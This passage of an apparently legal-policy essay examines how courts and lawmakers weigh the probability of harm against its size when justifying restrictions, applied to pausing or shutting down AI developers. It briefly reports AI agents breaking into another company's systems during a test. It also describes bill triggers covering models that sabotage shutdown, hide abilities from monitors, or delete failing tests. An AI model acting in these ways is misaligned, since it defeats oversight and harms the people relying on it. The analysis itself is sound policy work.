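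Alexy replies that judges compare how much things matter under the constitution, not the things themselves, and that this takes only a shared point of view and a rough scale. His main example is a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks in damages, which the constitutional judges considered a serious interference with free expression. They thought the first insult was at most a moderate harm, because the magazine gave joke surnames to many people, including the federal president, so damages for it were disproportionate. They considered the second humiliating and therefore serious, so damages for it could stand. People can dispute these grades, but they have to give reasons, which others can answer.

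This is a good reply to the claim that balancing is arbitrary, but it doesn't justify multiplying the grades. "Light, moderate, serious" is an order, and it doesn't show how much worse serious is than moderate. The outcome can therefore depend on which numbers are assigned to the grades, and no constitution contains either of the two sets compared here. Suppose release limits on an AI company are a moderate interference, and the harm they address is serious but only plausible, which gives it a weight of ½. With the values 1, 2 and 4, the result is 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a tie, and the limits survive. With 1, 2 and 3, it is 2 ÷ (3 × ½) = 1.33, and they fail.

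Alexy largely concedes this. He says the numbers illustrate the structure and the real premises are judgements about degree. Gorzoni, who defends him, agrees that the scale only ranks, and claims that balancing gives a rational answer in some cases but not all. On that modest reading, judges can use the formula to identify what they have to argue about, but not to decide a close case.

Rule S uses dollars as a common unit, but somebody still has to decide how much a lost liberty or a destroyed business is worth compared with a death. Officials can hide that judgement more easily in a cost estimate than judges can in a published opinion.

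### The search for sleepers

A counter-terrorism case shows the limits of how German police law combines evidence and stakes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators learned that some of the attackers had lived in Germany. Police across the country then looked for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they receive orders. The police collected records from universities, local registration offices and the national register of foreigners, and used computers to pick out men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, were or had been students, and came from listed countries with mostly Muslim populations.

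A local court in North Rhine-Westphalia approved the search on October 2, 2001. Public bodies in the state handed over about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 matched the profile. Nationwide, state police sent nearly 32,000 records to the federal police. By the time of the ruling, the searches had not identified any sleepers. A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the local order, lost in two higher courts, and won in the Federal Constitutional Court (2006).

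The state's police law allowed such a search only against a present danger to the state or to someone's life, limb or liberty. The lower courts had ruled that the general threat after the attacks met this standard. The constitutional court upheld the statute but ruled that this reading violated the student's right to control his personal data.

The judges accepted that the search had a legitimate aim and was necessary. They also found it suitable, since a measure can be suitable even if it produces few useful results. They decided the case at the balancing stage, where they applied what German lawyers call the *Je-desto-Formel*, roughly the "the more, the less" formula. The graver the possible harm and the lighter the interference, the less probable the harm has to be, and the less certain the facts behind the police's suspicion have to be.

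So far this resembles rule S, but the judges added that the police always need a sufficient probability of harm, however weighty the interest they are protecting. For any serious interference, the suspicion must also rest on specific facts. For a search on this scale, the two conditions together required a concrete danger, meaning that harm is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future in the particular case. Neither the general threat of terrorism nor international tension met this standard. The police would have needed facts suggesting, for instance, that someone was preparing an attack.

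Rule S could easily have given the opposite result. Suppose the search cost $100 million, including the loss of privacy, and had a one-in-ten chance of stopping an attack as deadly as September 11. At $10 million for each of about 3,000 deaths, the harm would be $30 billion, and p* would be 3.3%. These figures are invented, but in October 2001 few officials would have put the chance of another attack below 3.3%.

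The minimum threshold was not especially high. Gorzoni notes that the judges did not require the "present danger" named in the statute, because waiting for one might mean acting too late. The threshold was also open to argument, since Judge Evelyn Haas considered the same factors in her dissent and reached a different conclusion.

The interference was so heavy because the search covered millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything, and selected them partly by religion, which could stigmatise them. It could also combine enough data to come close to a personality profile. The judges held that the less a person has done to prompt a measure, the more severe the interference.

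That principle carries over to AI. A moratorium on all large training runs would burden companies that had given no cause for it, whereas an order against a company whose model had broken out of a test environment would not. The escape would also count as a specific fact, unlike a general worry about advanced AI. Anthropic's measured acceleration is also a fact about one company, but a judge following the 2006 ruling would probably want facts linking that acceleration to a particular harm before allowing a pause.

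The comparison is imperfect because the student was defending his privacy, while a developer would be defending its business. The tobacco case suggests that German judges give legislatures more freedom to restrict business, so they might accept a lower floor for developers.

A later Federal Constitutional Court ruling (2016) extended the requirement to police use of the data they collect. Police may use data from bugging a home or secretly searching a computer for a new purpose only if the signs of danger would have justified collecting it for that purpose. If courts applied the same idea to companies, an AI inspectorate with remote access to a developer's systems could not freely pass what it found to other agencies.

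### A bank and an antibiotic

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered every financial firm in the country to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, saying that the bank had provided services to organisations involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The statute allowed such an order only if the Treasury reasonably believed that the programme posed a significant risk to Britain's national interests, and nobody disputed how serious the possible harm was.

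The UK Supreme Court nevertheless struck down the order in *Bank Mellat*, by five votes to four. Lord Sumption, for the majority, accepted that judges should give ministers a lot of room on nuclear proliferation. But the Treasury had not explained why it had singled out this bank. The danger it described was that firms buying parts for the programme would pay for them through an Iranian bank, perhaps without the bank knowing, and other Iranian banks could be used in the same way. The majority found the order irrational and disproportionate. Lord Reed, whose statement of the four steps British courts still use, dissented on the result because he thought the Treasury could reasonably act against a bank with known links to the programme. By six votes to three, the justices also held that the Treasury should have warned the bank and heard its side before making the order.

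So the order was struck down even though the stakes were very high, and the size of p had little to do with it. A government that paused Anthropic's training while letting companies with equally capable models continue would need a better explanation than the Treasury gave. It might single out Anthropic simply because METR's visit had produced more evidence about it than about its rivals. That would punish Anthropic for letting inspectors in and discourage its rivals from doing the same.

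Pfizer lost its case against the European Union's ban on virginiamycin, although the evidence for the ban was incomplete. Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, and a Pfizer subsidiary was the world's only producer. Denmark had found resistant bacteria in livestock and worried that the resistance would spread to people, for whom a related drug was becoming a last resort against some hospital infections. The EU's scientific advisers concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but in December 1998 the EU's governments banned it along with three other antibiotics.

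The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that governments need not wait for conclusive scientific proof of a risk. But the available data must support the concern. Governments cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture, and they cannot demand zero risk, because no product meets that standard. Once the evidence meets this minimum, the level of risk a society accepts is a political choice, and governments may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. They may also depart from their advisers' opinion if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The court considered public health important enough to justify even a heavy loss for the company, and the ban came with a duty to review it within about two years.

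For AI, the rule against hypothetical risk applies most directly to the phrase "cannot rule out". Anthropic and OpenAI were free to use it as a trigger for restricting their own models, but an EU regulator that imposed a pause on that basis alone would probably lose in court. The regulator would need data, such as test results showing part of the dangerous ability, though *Pfizer* does not require the data to show that the danger is more likely than not.

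### How far American law goes

The United States has no general proportionality test. When a legislature restricts a business, courts usually ask only whether it could have had a rational reason. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", which is almost the opposite of the holding in *Pfizer*. If Congress itself ordered a pause of large training runs, a developer would have little chance of defeating it by arguing only that the evidence was weak.

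Agencies have less freedom. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an arbitrary decision. Since a 1983 case about car airbags, agencies have had to explain how the facts they found support their choice, and to consider obvious alternatives. The Treasury's order against Bank Mellat would have been vulnerable on the same grounds. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court faulted the agency for ignoring cost when it decided to regulate power plants. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was not even rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefit. That comes close to the balance step, although the decision depended on the wording of one statute.

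American courts apply something like the full test when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government must then have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Developers could argue that training or publishing a model is speech, but it is unsettled how far judges would agree. If they did, an American pause order could face stricter review than a European one. If they did not, developers might still seek compensation under the Constitution's protection of property, though their prospects would be doubtful. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment to the landowners, and most proposed pauses in AI training are much shorter.

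## How a stakes-based rule can justify any measure, and what limits it

Rule S has no built-in limit on what enormous stakes can justify, though European judges would probably stop a minister who relied on them and little else. On the invented ladder, a $100 trillion harm justified a shutdown at a probability of 0.65%. If an official values each of the world's eight billion people at $10 million, L becomes $80,000 trillion and the probability needed falls to about one in 120,000. Adding the people who might be born in later centuries lowers it further. If L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies a shutdown.

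Small developers are no safer from closure under such a rule, because closing them costs less. Suppose that closing a start-up costs $50 million and would prevent 80% of a $100 trillion harm if its model were dangerous. Closing it is then worth the cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above one in 1.6 million. Even to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is that low, the start-up would need about 4.8 million trials in a row without a failure.

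Some proposals would cover every leading developer, however careful it has been. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers to end production of chips that can train new frontier models. Companies could keep running existing models, but training would stop for perhaps ten years.

It is also hard to catch an official who exaggerates. The person who wants to use a power often estimates the possible harm as well, and a larger estimate always strengthens the case for using it. Very low probability estimates are hard to check against experience. If one official puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 a year and another at one in a million, the first estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without a disaster and the second implies nearly 100%, so ten such years barely help anyone choose between them. By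 contrast, three years without a disaster would cast serious doubt on an estimate of 60% a year.

### From *Dennis* to *Brandenburg*

American courts once applied a rule of this kind to political speech. In July 1948 a grand jury indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to organise a party that taught and advocated the violent overthrow of the government, a crime under the Smith Act of 1940. The grand jury did not charge them with planning an actual uprising. After a nine-month trial, a jury convicted eleven of the leaders. The judge sentenced ten to five years in prison and the eleventh, a decorated war veteran, to three.

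The Supreme Court had often asked in such cases whether the speech created a "clear and present danger" of something the government had a right to prevent. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that a revolution was close, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Dennis v. United States*. When the appeal reached Learned Hand, he asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait. He answered that judges should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified as much interference with speech as was necessary to avoid the danger.

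In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the six, adopted Hand's wording but barely discounted the harm for improbability. He called the government's survival the "ultimate value of any society", which gave L the highest possible value. He then refused to measure the danger by a revolution's chance of success, because even a hopeless attempt would do enough damage.

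That left the chance of an attempt, which Vinson inferred from the party's discipline and the tense state of the world. He wrote that the lack of any attempt between 1945 and 1948 was "of course no answer". The jury never decided how great the danger was, because the trial judge had ruled on that himself as a question of law. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called the American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and thought the public had already rejected them.

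Prosecutors later charged more than a hundred lower-ranking Communists. In *Yates v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of fourteen party officials in California. The Court distinguished between teaching an abstract doctrine and urging people to act on it. Most of the remaining prosecutions then collapsed.

Defenders of rule S can fairly say that the justices applied it badly. An honest estimate of the chance of a Communist uprising in 1948 would have been tiny, and Hand's wording allowed only the interference that was *necessary*. But nothing in the test required an honest estimate, and the judges who applied it shared the fears of the time.

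The replacement came from the case of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio who in 1964 invited a television reporter to film a rally of hooded men, some of them armed. He said in a speech that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

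In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Brandenburg's conviction. A state may now punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Under this test, a judge does not ask how terrible the lawless action would be. The opinion cited *Dennis v. United States* without overruling it, but the new test is still the controlling precedent on illegal advocacy.

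Requiring that the harm be imminent forces the police to wait. That is tolerable for speech because other people can answer a speaker, and officers can usually step in once a crowd starts to move. Vinson thought the government could not wait with the Communists. He wrote that if the ingredients of a reaction were present, nobody could require the government to hold back until someone added the catalyst. He was wrong about the Communists, but people who worry about a runaway research loop make the same argument and may have a better case, since a loop might leave no time between the first clear sign and the harm. A rule for AI could keep *Brandenburg*'s fixed threshold of likelihood and drop its requirement of imminence.

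### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American intelligence officers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind described the meeting in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and read the passage aloud in a PBS interview of the same title. If there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was not about analysis or "finding a preponderance of evidence", which is one of the standards of proof a legislature might choose for rule E.

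Critics of rule S often cite Cheney's version, but it is a different rule. Rule S multiplies the harm by 1%, while Cheney's version multiplies it by 100%. Suppose L is $1 trillion and p is 1%. Under rule S, the expected harm is $10 billion, and the official chooses release limits, with a total expected cost of $9 billion. An official who treats the 1% as a certainty expects $1 trillion in harm and orders a shutdown, with a true total expected cost of $152 billion. Overstating L a hundredfold has the same effect as overstating p a hundredfold, because only their product matters, so an official can justify the same shutdown by quoting a larger disaster, without claiming certainty.

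Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the Iraq war, according to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006). Consortium News, reviewing his book, adds that the doctrine sidelined the CIA, whose analysts had found no link between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Sullivan (2006), in *The One Percent Doctrine, RIP?*, accepts that the doctrine helps explain why officials ignored the caveats in the intelligence on Iraq, but points out that the administration did nothing comparable about North Korea, which by then claimed to have nuclear weapons.

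Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) argues that the doctrine was useful mainly as a reason to ignore analysis that officials did not want, since nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening and the administration plainly did not respond to every such threat as if it were certain. When every threat qualifies, officials have to choose among them on some other ground, which the rule doesn't require them to disclose.

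The evidence that the doctrine caused the war is weaker than the book's title suggests. Suskind reconstructed private meetings from his sources' accounts, and he reports that some people at briefings thought the war's main aim was to make an example of Saddam Hussein. In public, officials claimed far more than a 1% chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" it had them, and in an official estimate that October, intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that it had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A government following rule E could have made the same mistake if it had believed the estimate. The doctrine may have made officials less curious about whether the estimate was right.

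The war would also have been hard to justify at a 1% probability. The Congressional Research Service later put its direct cost to the United States at about $815 billion. To justify that cost for a 1% danger, L would have to be more than $81 trillion, about twice the world's economic output in 2003, even if the invasion was certain to remove the danger and the deaths it caused were left out.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

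Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that there are no past data to calibrate estimates of AI risk is part of a longer argument against using those estimates to justify restrictions. They made this argument in a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a forecaster can support a probability in only three ways.

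One way to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none. Another is to work from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts let them extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI technology and its governance will develop. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

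Those judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them put the risk close to zero.

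A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1% and so overstates every smaller risk, perhaps by a factor of thousands. On one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better, and on another about a trillion. Under the first method, though, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never make up the lost score, so a person who is unsure has a reason to give the higher figure.

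Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the people who forecast AI extinction are a biased sample. Researchers often enter the field because they think AI will change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community a high estimate of the risk has become a sign of commitment. These biases are plausible but hard to measure, and the essay leaves out possible biases in the other direction, such as researchers' financial interest in the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the omission by saying that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. In their view, a liberal state should not limit liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

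The spread of estimates has little effect on what rule S requires. If L is $80,000 trillion, the rule requires a shutdown at a probability of 0.0008%. The low end of the AI experts' range, 0.25%, is about 300 times that, so the rule requires one whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their strongest point is the one about legitimacy, because the rule gives the same harsh answer for nearly every estimate.

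Their later writing relies less on the quality of forecasts. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took up their view that AI is a normal technology like electricity. He agreed with much of what they said about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They answered him that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

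They write that a measure is more extraordinary, and needs stronger justification, the more it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They would accept some modest measures, such as voluntary tests before release, if governments did them well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect harsh measures to work poorly. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Restricting a few companies would gain little time, and officials would need ever wider powers to keep the restrictions effective, including control over models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their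 software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In terms of rule S, they are arguing that e is low and C is high, and their argument would hold even if everybody agreed on p.

This argument fits some dangers better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns criminals and hostile states misusing a model, so the developer is a third party. A developer is much closer to being responsible when its own system does the damage. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, one of the incidents behind the calls for a slowdown that Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes. Better-defended hospitals might also be little help against a self-sustaining research loop. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts such a loop within two to ten years and argues that it would overturn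 Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI cannot do. Narayanan told an interviewer in 2026 that existential threats are a valid concern, but that he expects AI's effects to take decades.

### The case for weighing tiny probabilities

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who had done much to popularise Hand's negligence formula, defended this kind of weighing in *Catastrophe* (2004). His examples included asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He argued that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, which makes no sense when the possible loss is the human race. He put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. Even so, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction each year is an expected loss of $60 million a year, enough to justify some spending on prevention.

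Posner also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows the probability, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what a government spends on prevention by the size of the harm. If a government spends $6 million a year to remove a $600 trillion danger, it is acting as if the yearly chance were one in 100 million. Officials who think the chance is higher should spend more. The method shows what probability the spending implies, though it doesn't estimate p itself. It is often easier to judge whether a danger is more or less likely than one in 100 million than to name a figure.

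Posner's examples mostly concern spending, where a mistake wastes money. But he also argued that civil liberties should give way as the danger grows, for instance in the fight against bioterrorism. Critics of rule S fear this consequence, and his method sets no limit on it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the reasoning to its limit in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far none has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, for example, some city would be burning most of the time, because a few people in any large population would want to use one. Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce a black ball, and that only much stronger policing and global governance could then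 prevent devastation.

To show what that might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that streams sound and video to monitoring stations. He estimates that it would cost less than 1% of world economic output. If C counts only money, this would be cheap protection against the end of civilisation under rule S.

Bostrom does not recommend this. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he says that even if it is, it would give only one reason for such powers, which other reasons might outweigh. He warns that a state with that much surveillance could become a lasting tyranny, and that a world government could itself cause a catastrophe. People who cite the paper as a call for total surveillance leave out these caveats. But the paper does show how easily rule S can justify extreme measures. Once someone accepts the premise, the only objections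 left are the costs Bostrom lists, which are very hard to quantify.

Aryeh Englander, a reader, commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay that uncertainty cuts both ways. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.

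Englander is right that a decision not to act also rests on an estimate. On the invented ladder, with L at $100 trillion, a government that refuses even to inspect a laboratory is acting as if p were below one in 50,000, and one that goes no further than release limits is acting as if it were below 0.06%. But this doesn't settle who should have to defend the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to restrict freedom, while Englander in effect splits it between the two sides. The difference hardly matters for inspections, because they cost so little, but it decides whether a shutdown is justified.

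### Enormous stakes on both sides

Restrictions on AI could also cause enormous harm. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Governments with the power to halt any training run might use it against critics or keep the best models for themselves. Slowing advanced AI might delay cures for diseases by years. Anthropic, which warns about losing control of self-improving systems, also writes that they could bring enormous good in science and healthcare.

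Supporters and opponents of restrictions can both worry about concentrated power. In Axios' *First look* (2026), advocates of an international slowdown list the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries among the risks of racing ahead. Opponents of regulation fear that a slowdown would concentrate power in the state.

Let q be the chance that a pause causes a large harm of its own, and M the size of that harm. The pause then pays only if

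p × L × e > C + q × M.

Suppose p is 0.1%, L and M are both $100 trillion, and the pause costs $20 billion and prevents 60% of the harm. The pause then prevents $60 billion of expected harm, so it does more good than damage only if q, the chance of a lasting tyranny, is below 0.04%. The rule's verdict could therefore depend on whether that chance is 0.03% or 0.05%, and no evidence could distinguish the two.

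If both sides claim infinite stakes, the rule gives no answer, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since a god who punishes belief is also possible, and the wager gives no way to choose between that god and one who rewards it.

Large stakes on both sides do not make every measure doubtful. An inspection does not give anyone the lead or reduce the number of diseases cured, so q × M is close to zero and the original comparison stands. The difficulty arises mostly on rungs 3 and 4. Opponents of regulation face it too when they argue that "we cannot slow down, because losing to China would be catastrophic." That argument is also based on stakes, so its strength depends on how probable the loss is and how much a particular pause would add to that probability.

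### A floor under the evidence

Legislators who want to keep some version of rule S can restrict it in several ways. The most obvious is an evidence floor, such as the German judges' demand for specific facts in the sleepers case. For example, if a statute bars pauses and shutdowns unless p is at least 5%, and the evidence puts p at 1%, regulators can't order either one, however large the possible harm.

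If L really is $100 trillion, the expected harm is $1 trillion. A shutdown would have a total expected cost of $350 billion, with $150 billion for the shutdown itself and $200 billion for the harm it fails to prevent. The floor rules out a shutdown and leaves release limits as the harshest option, at a total expected cost of $702 billion. The floor therefore adds $352 billion to the expected cost.

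Suppose instead that L is really $1 trillion and the regulator wrongly believes it is $100 trillion. Without a floor, the regulator orders the shutdown, for a total of $152 billion. With the floor, the regulator has to impose release limits instead, for a total of $9 billion, so the floor saves $143 billion.

Let r be the chance that the higher figure is right. The floor is better on average if 143 × (1 − r) is greater than 352 × r, which means r is below about 29%. A legislature should want the floor if it thinks a $100 trillion harm is less likely than that but expects its regulators to be sure of it.

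A floor would be harder to justify with a careful regulator. If r is 29%, a regulator who averages the two figures gets an L of about $30 trillion and orders a pause, and the floor then costs about $71 billion. If r is below about 5%, the careful regulator chooses release limits anyway and the floor changes nothing. So in this example a floor never improves on the decisions of a regulator who weighs the possibilities honestly, but it protects against one who doesn't. *Dennis* and the one percent doctrine are reasons to want that protection.

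The floor costs more as p approaches it. At 4.9%, with L at $100 trillion, it costs $2.3 trillion. Officials whose estimate fell just below the floor would have a strong incentive to raise it by a tenth of a percentage point, and they probably could, because p for a runaway loop is largely a matter of judgement. The floor is harder to evade if the statute also requires supporting data, as the court in *Pfizer* did.

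### A cap on the stakes

A legislature could instead cap the value of L that officials may use. This would set a minimum probability for each measure, with higher minimums for harsher measures. With a cap of $10 trillion, the minimum would be 0.02% for an inspection, 0.076% for release limits, 0.6% for a pause and 6.5% for a shutdown.

The table compares the two limits when p is 1% and the regulator believes that L is $100 trillion.

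| Limit | Measure ordered | Total expected cost if L is $100tn | Total expected cost if L is $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shutdown | $350bn | $152bn |
| 5% floor on rungs 3 and 4 | Release limits | $702bn | $9bn |
| $10tn cap | Pause | $420bn | $24bn |

The cap loses $70 billion compared with the best choice if the regulator is right, and $15 billion if the regulator is wrong. Both losses are much smaller than the largest losses in the other two rows. That is partly because $10 trillion lies between the two estimates, and a cap in the wrong place would do worse.

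A $10 trillion cap treats the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than a very deep recession. The top grade on Alexy's scale has the same defect. A cap also doesn't stop officials from exaggerating smaller harms. An official facing a $100 billion danger could still call it a $10 trillion one, which would cut the probability needed for a pause from 60% to 0.6%.

### Counting the harm of intervening

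The 1990s fight over encryption shows how officials can undercount C. Fearing that strong encryption would help criminals, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed a guaranteed way for it to read private messages. It also investigated a programmer for releasing an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan use the case as a warning. The harm from criminals was easy to imagine, while many of the useful applications the restrictions would have prevented did not exist yet.

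Adding such harms to C can change the result. Suppose that giving a government the power to shut down AI companies carries a 1% chance of an abuse that does $10 trillion of damage. That raises the cost of a shutdown by $100 billion, to $250 billion. With p at 1% and L at $100 trillion, the shutdown's total rises to $450 billion, and the pause becomes the better choice at $420 billion.

But this limit fails if L keeps growing. If someone raises L to $1,000 trillion, the pause leaves $4 trillion of expected harm and the shutdown leaves $2 trillion, so a $250 billion cost is small next to the difference. Counting the harm of intervening limits rule S only if the estimate of that harm can also grow, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

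### Orders that expire

A time limit reduces the cost of a mistaken order. If a six-month pause costs $20 billion and the cost builds up evenly, an order that lapses after 60 days costs about $7 billion, and inspectors can use the two months to find out whether the danger is real. A time limit helps much less with a shutdown, which a government can barely undo.

The 60-day limit is weak if officials can renew the order on the same grounds. The possible harm, L, will be just as large after 60 days, so if it justified the first order, it will justify renewal too. American presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. British ministers could also renew control orders indefinitely.

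A legislature can require new evidence each time an order is renewed, so that a government may act once on a weak suspicion but must strengthen its case to continue. But an order may then expire before evidence of a real danger appears. A developer could also wait for the order to expire and restart the same training run the next day, with the danger unchanged and the government's one chance to act on weak suspicion already used. The legislature can partly remedy this by requiring the developer to give inspectors access during the pause, and by extending the order for as long as the developer refuses.

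## The triggers in AI law, pending bills and the June 2026 Fable 5 order

No government has adopted rule E or rule S in its pure form. The European Union has a graded set of powers in force, members of Congress and the state of California have proposed emergency powers, and in June 2026 the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models, probably under an export law. These powers differ in how much evidence officials need, how large the possible harm must be, whether the measure has to fit the danger, and who can correct a mistake. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is a useful test of these powers because it is evidence of a possible danger without any incident.

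### Europe's four articles

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its main powers are in Articles 90 to 93.

Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, a standard close to reasonable suspicion. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information when it needs to check whether a developer is complying, even if it suspects nothing. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a wider risk, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself and ask for the source code. Article 93 covers harsher measures, including requiring a developer to reduce a risk once the Commission's own tests have raised "serious and substantiated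 concern".

Up to this point the articles work like rule E, requiring more evidence for harsher measures. But Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and the only written condition is that the step be "necessary and appropriate". As written, then, the article sets a lower evidence threshold for a recall than for an order to add safeguards. The drafters probably assumed that the Commission would turn to a recall only after milder steps had failed, and EU judges would apply proportionality in any case.

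On the size of the harm, the Act requires a "systemic risk", roughly one that comes from the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, public health, safety, security, rights or society. It sets this severity threshold in words, with no number of deaths or amount of damage, so officials can find that it has been met without estimating L.

A developer that ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

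The Commission could therefore investigate Anthropic, which sells its models in Europe, without first showing that its research is dangerous. Pausing a training run would be much harder. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the harshest measures in Article 93 concern models on sale. Under guidance the Commission published in 2025, a model's life cycle starts with its main training run. That gives officials an argument for asking about risks before release, but not clearly for stopping the run. The Commission has had its powers for less than four months, so there is little past practice to show how far it will go.

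### Waiting for an incident

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, to make a company cut off users, stop running a model or shut it down. The Secretary would first have to determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident has occurred", so evidence of a future danger would not be enough, however strong it was.

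The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

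Only the last requires a minimum level of harm. The loss-of-control definition is so broad that it might cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program.

The size of the danger matters only when the Secretary chooses a measure, which must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A deleted test could not reasonably justify closing down a model. But the wording ties the measure to the incident, and a minor incident can be evidence of a serious danger. If a model hid its ability to write working cyberweapons, for example, the concealment itself might have harmed nobody. The bill leaves it unclear whether the Secretary should respond to the concealment or to what it revealed. English family courts deal with this problem by requiring proof of the past event and then asking separately how likely future harm is. Lieu's bill requires a past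 incident but sets no standard for proving it, and it only hints at a separate assessment of future harm.

The bill also uses the phrase "evidence of a credible risk" in its rules on what companies must be able to do. The Secretary would have to require companies to maintain the technical means to stop their models. In writing those rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, for use when there is such evidence. The phrase is not a second trigger for government orders, because the part of the bill on those orders mentions only incidents that have already occurred.

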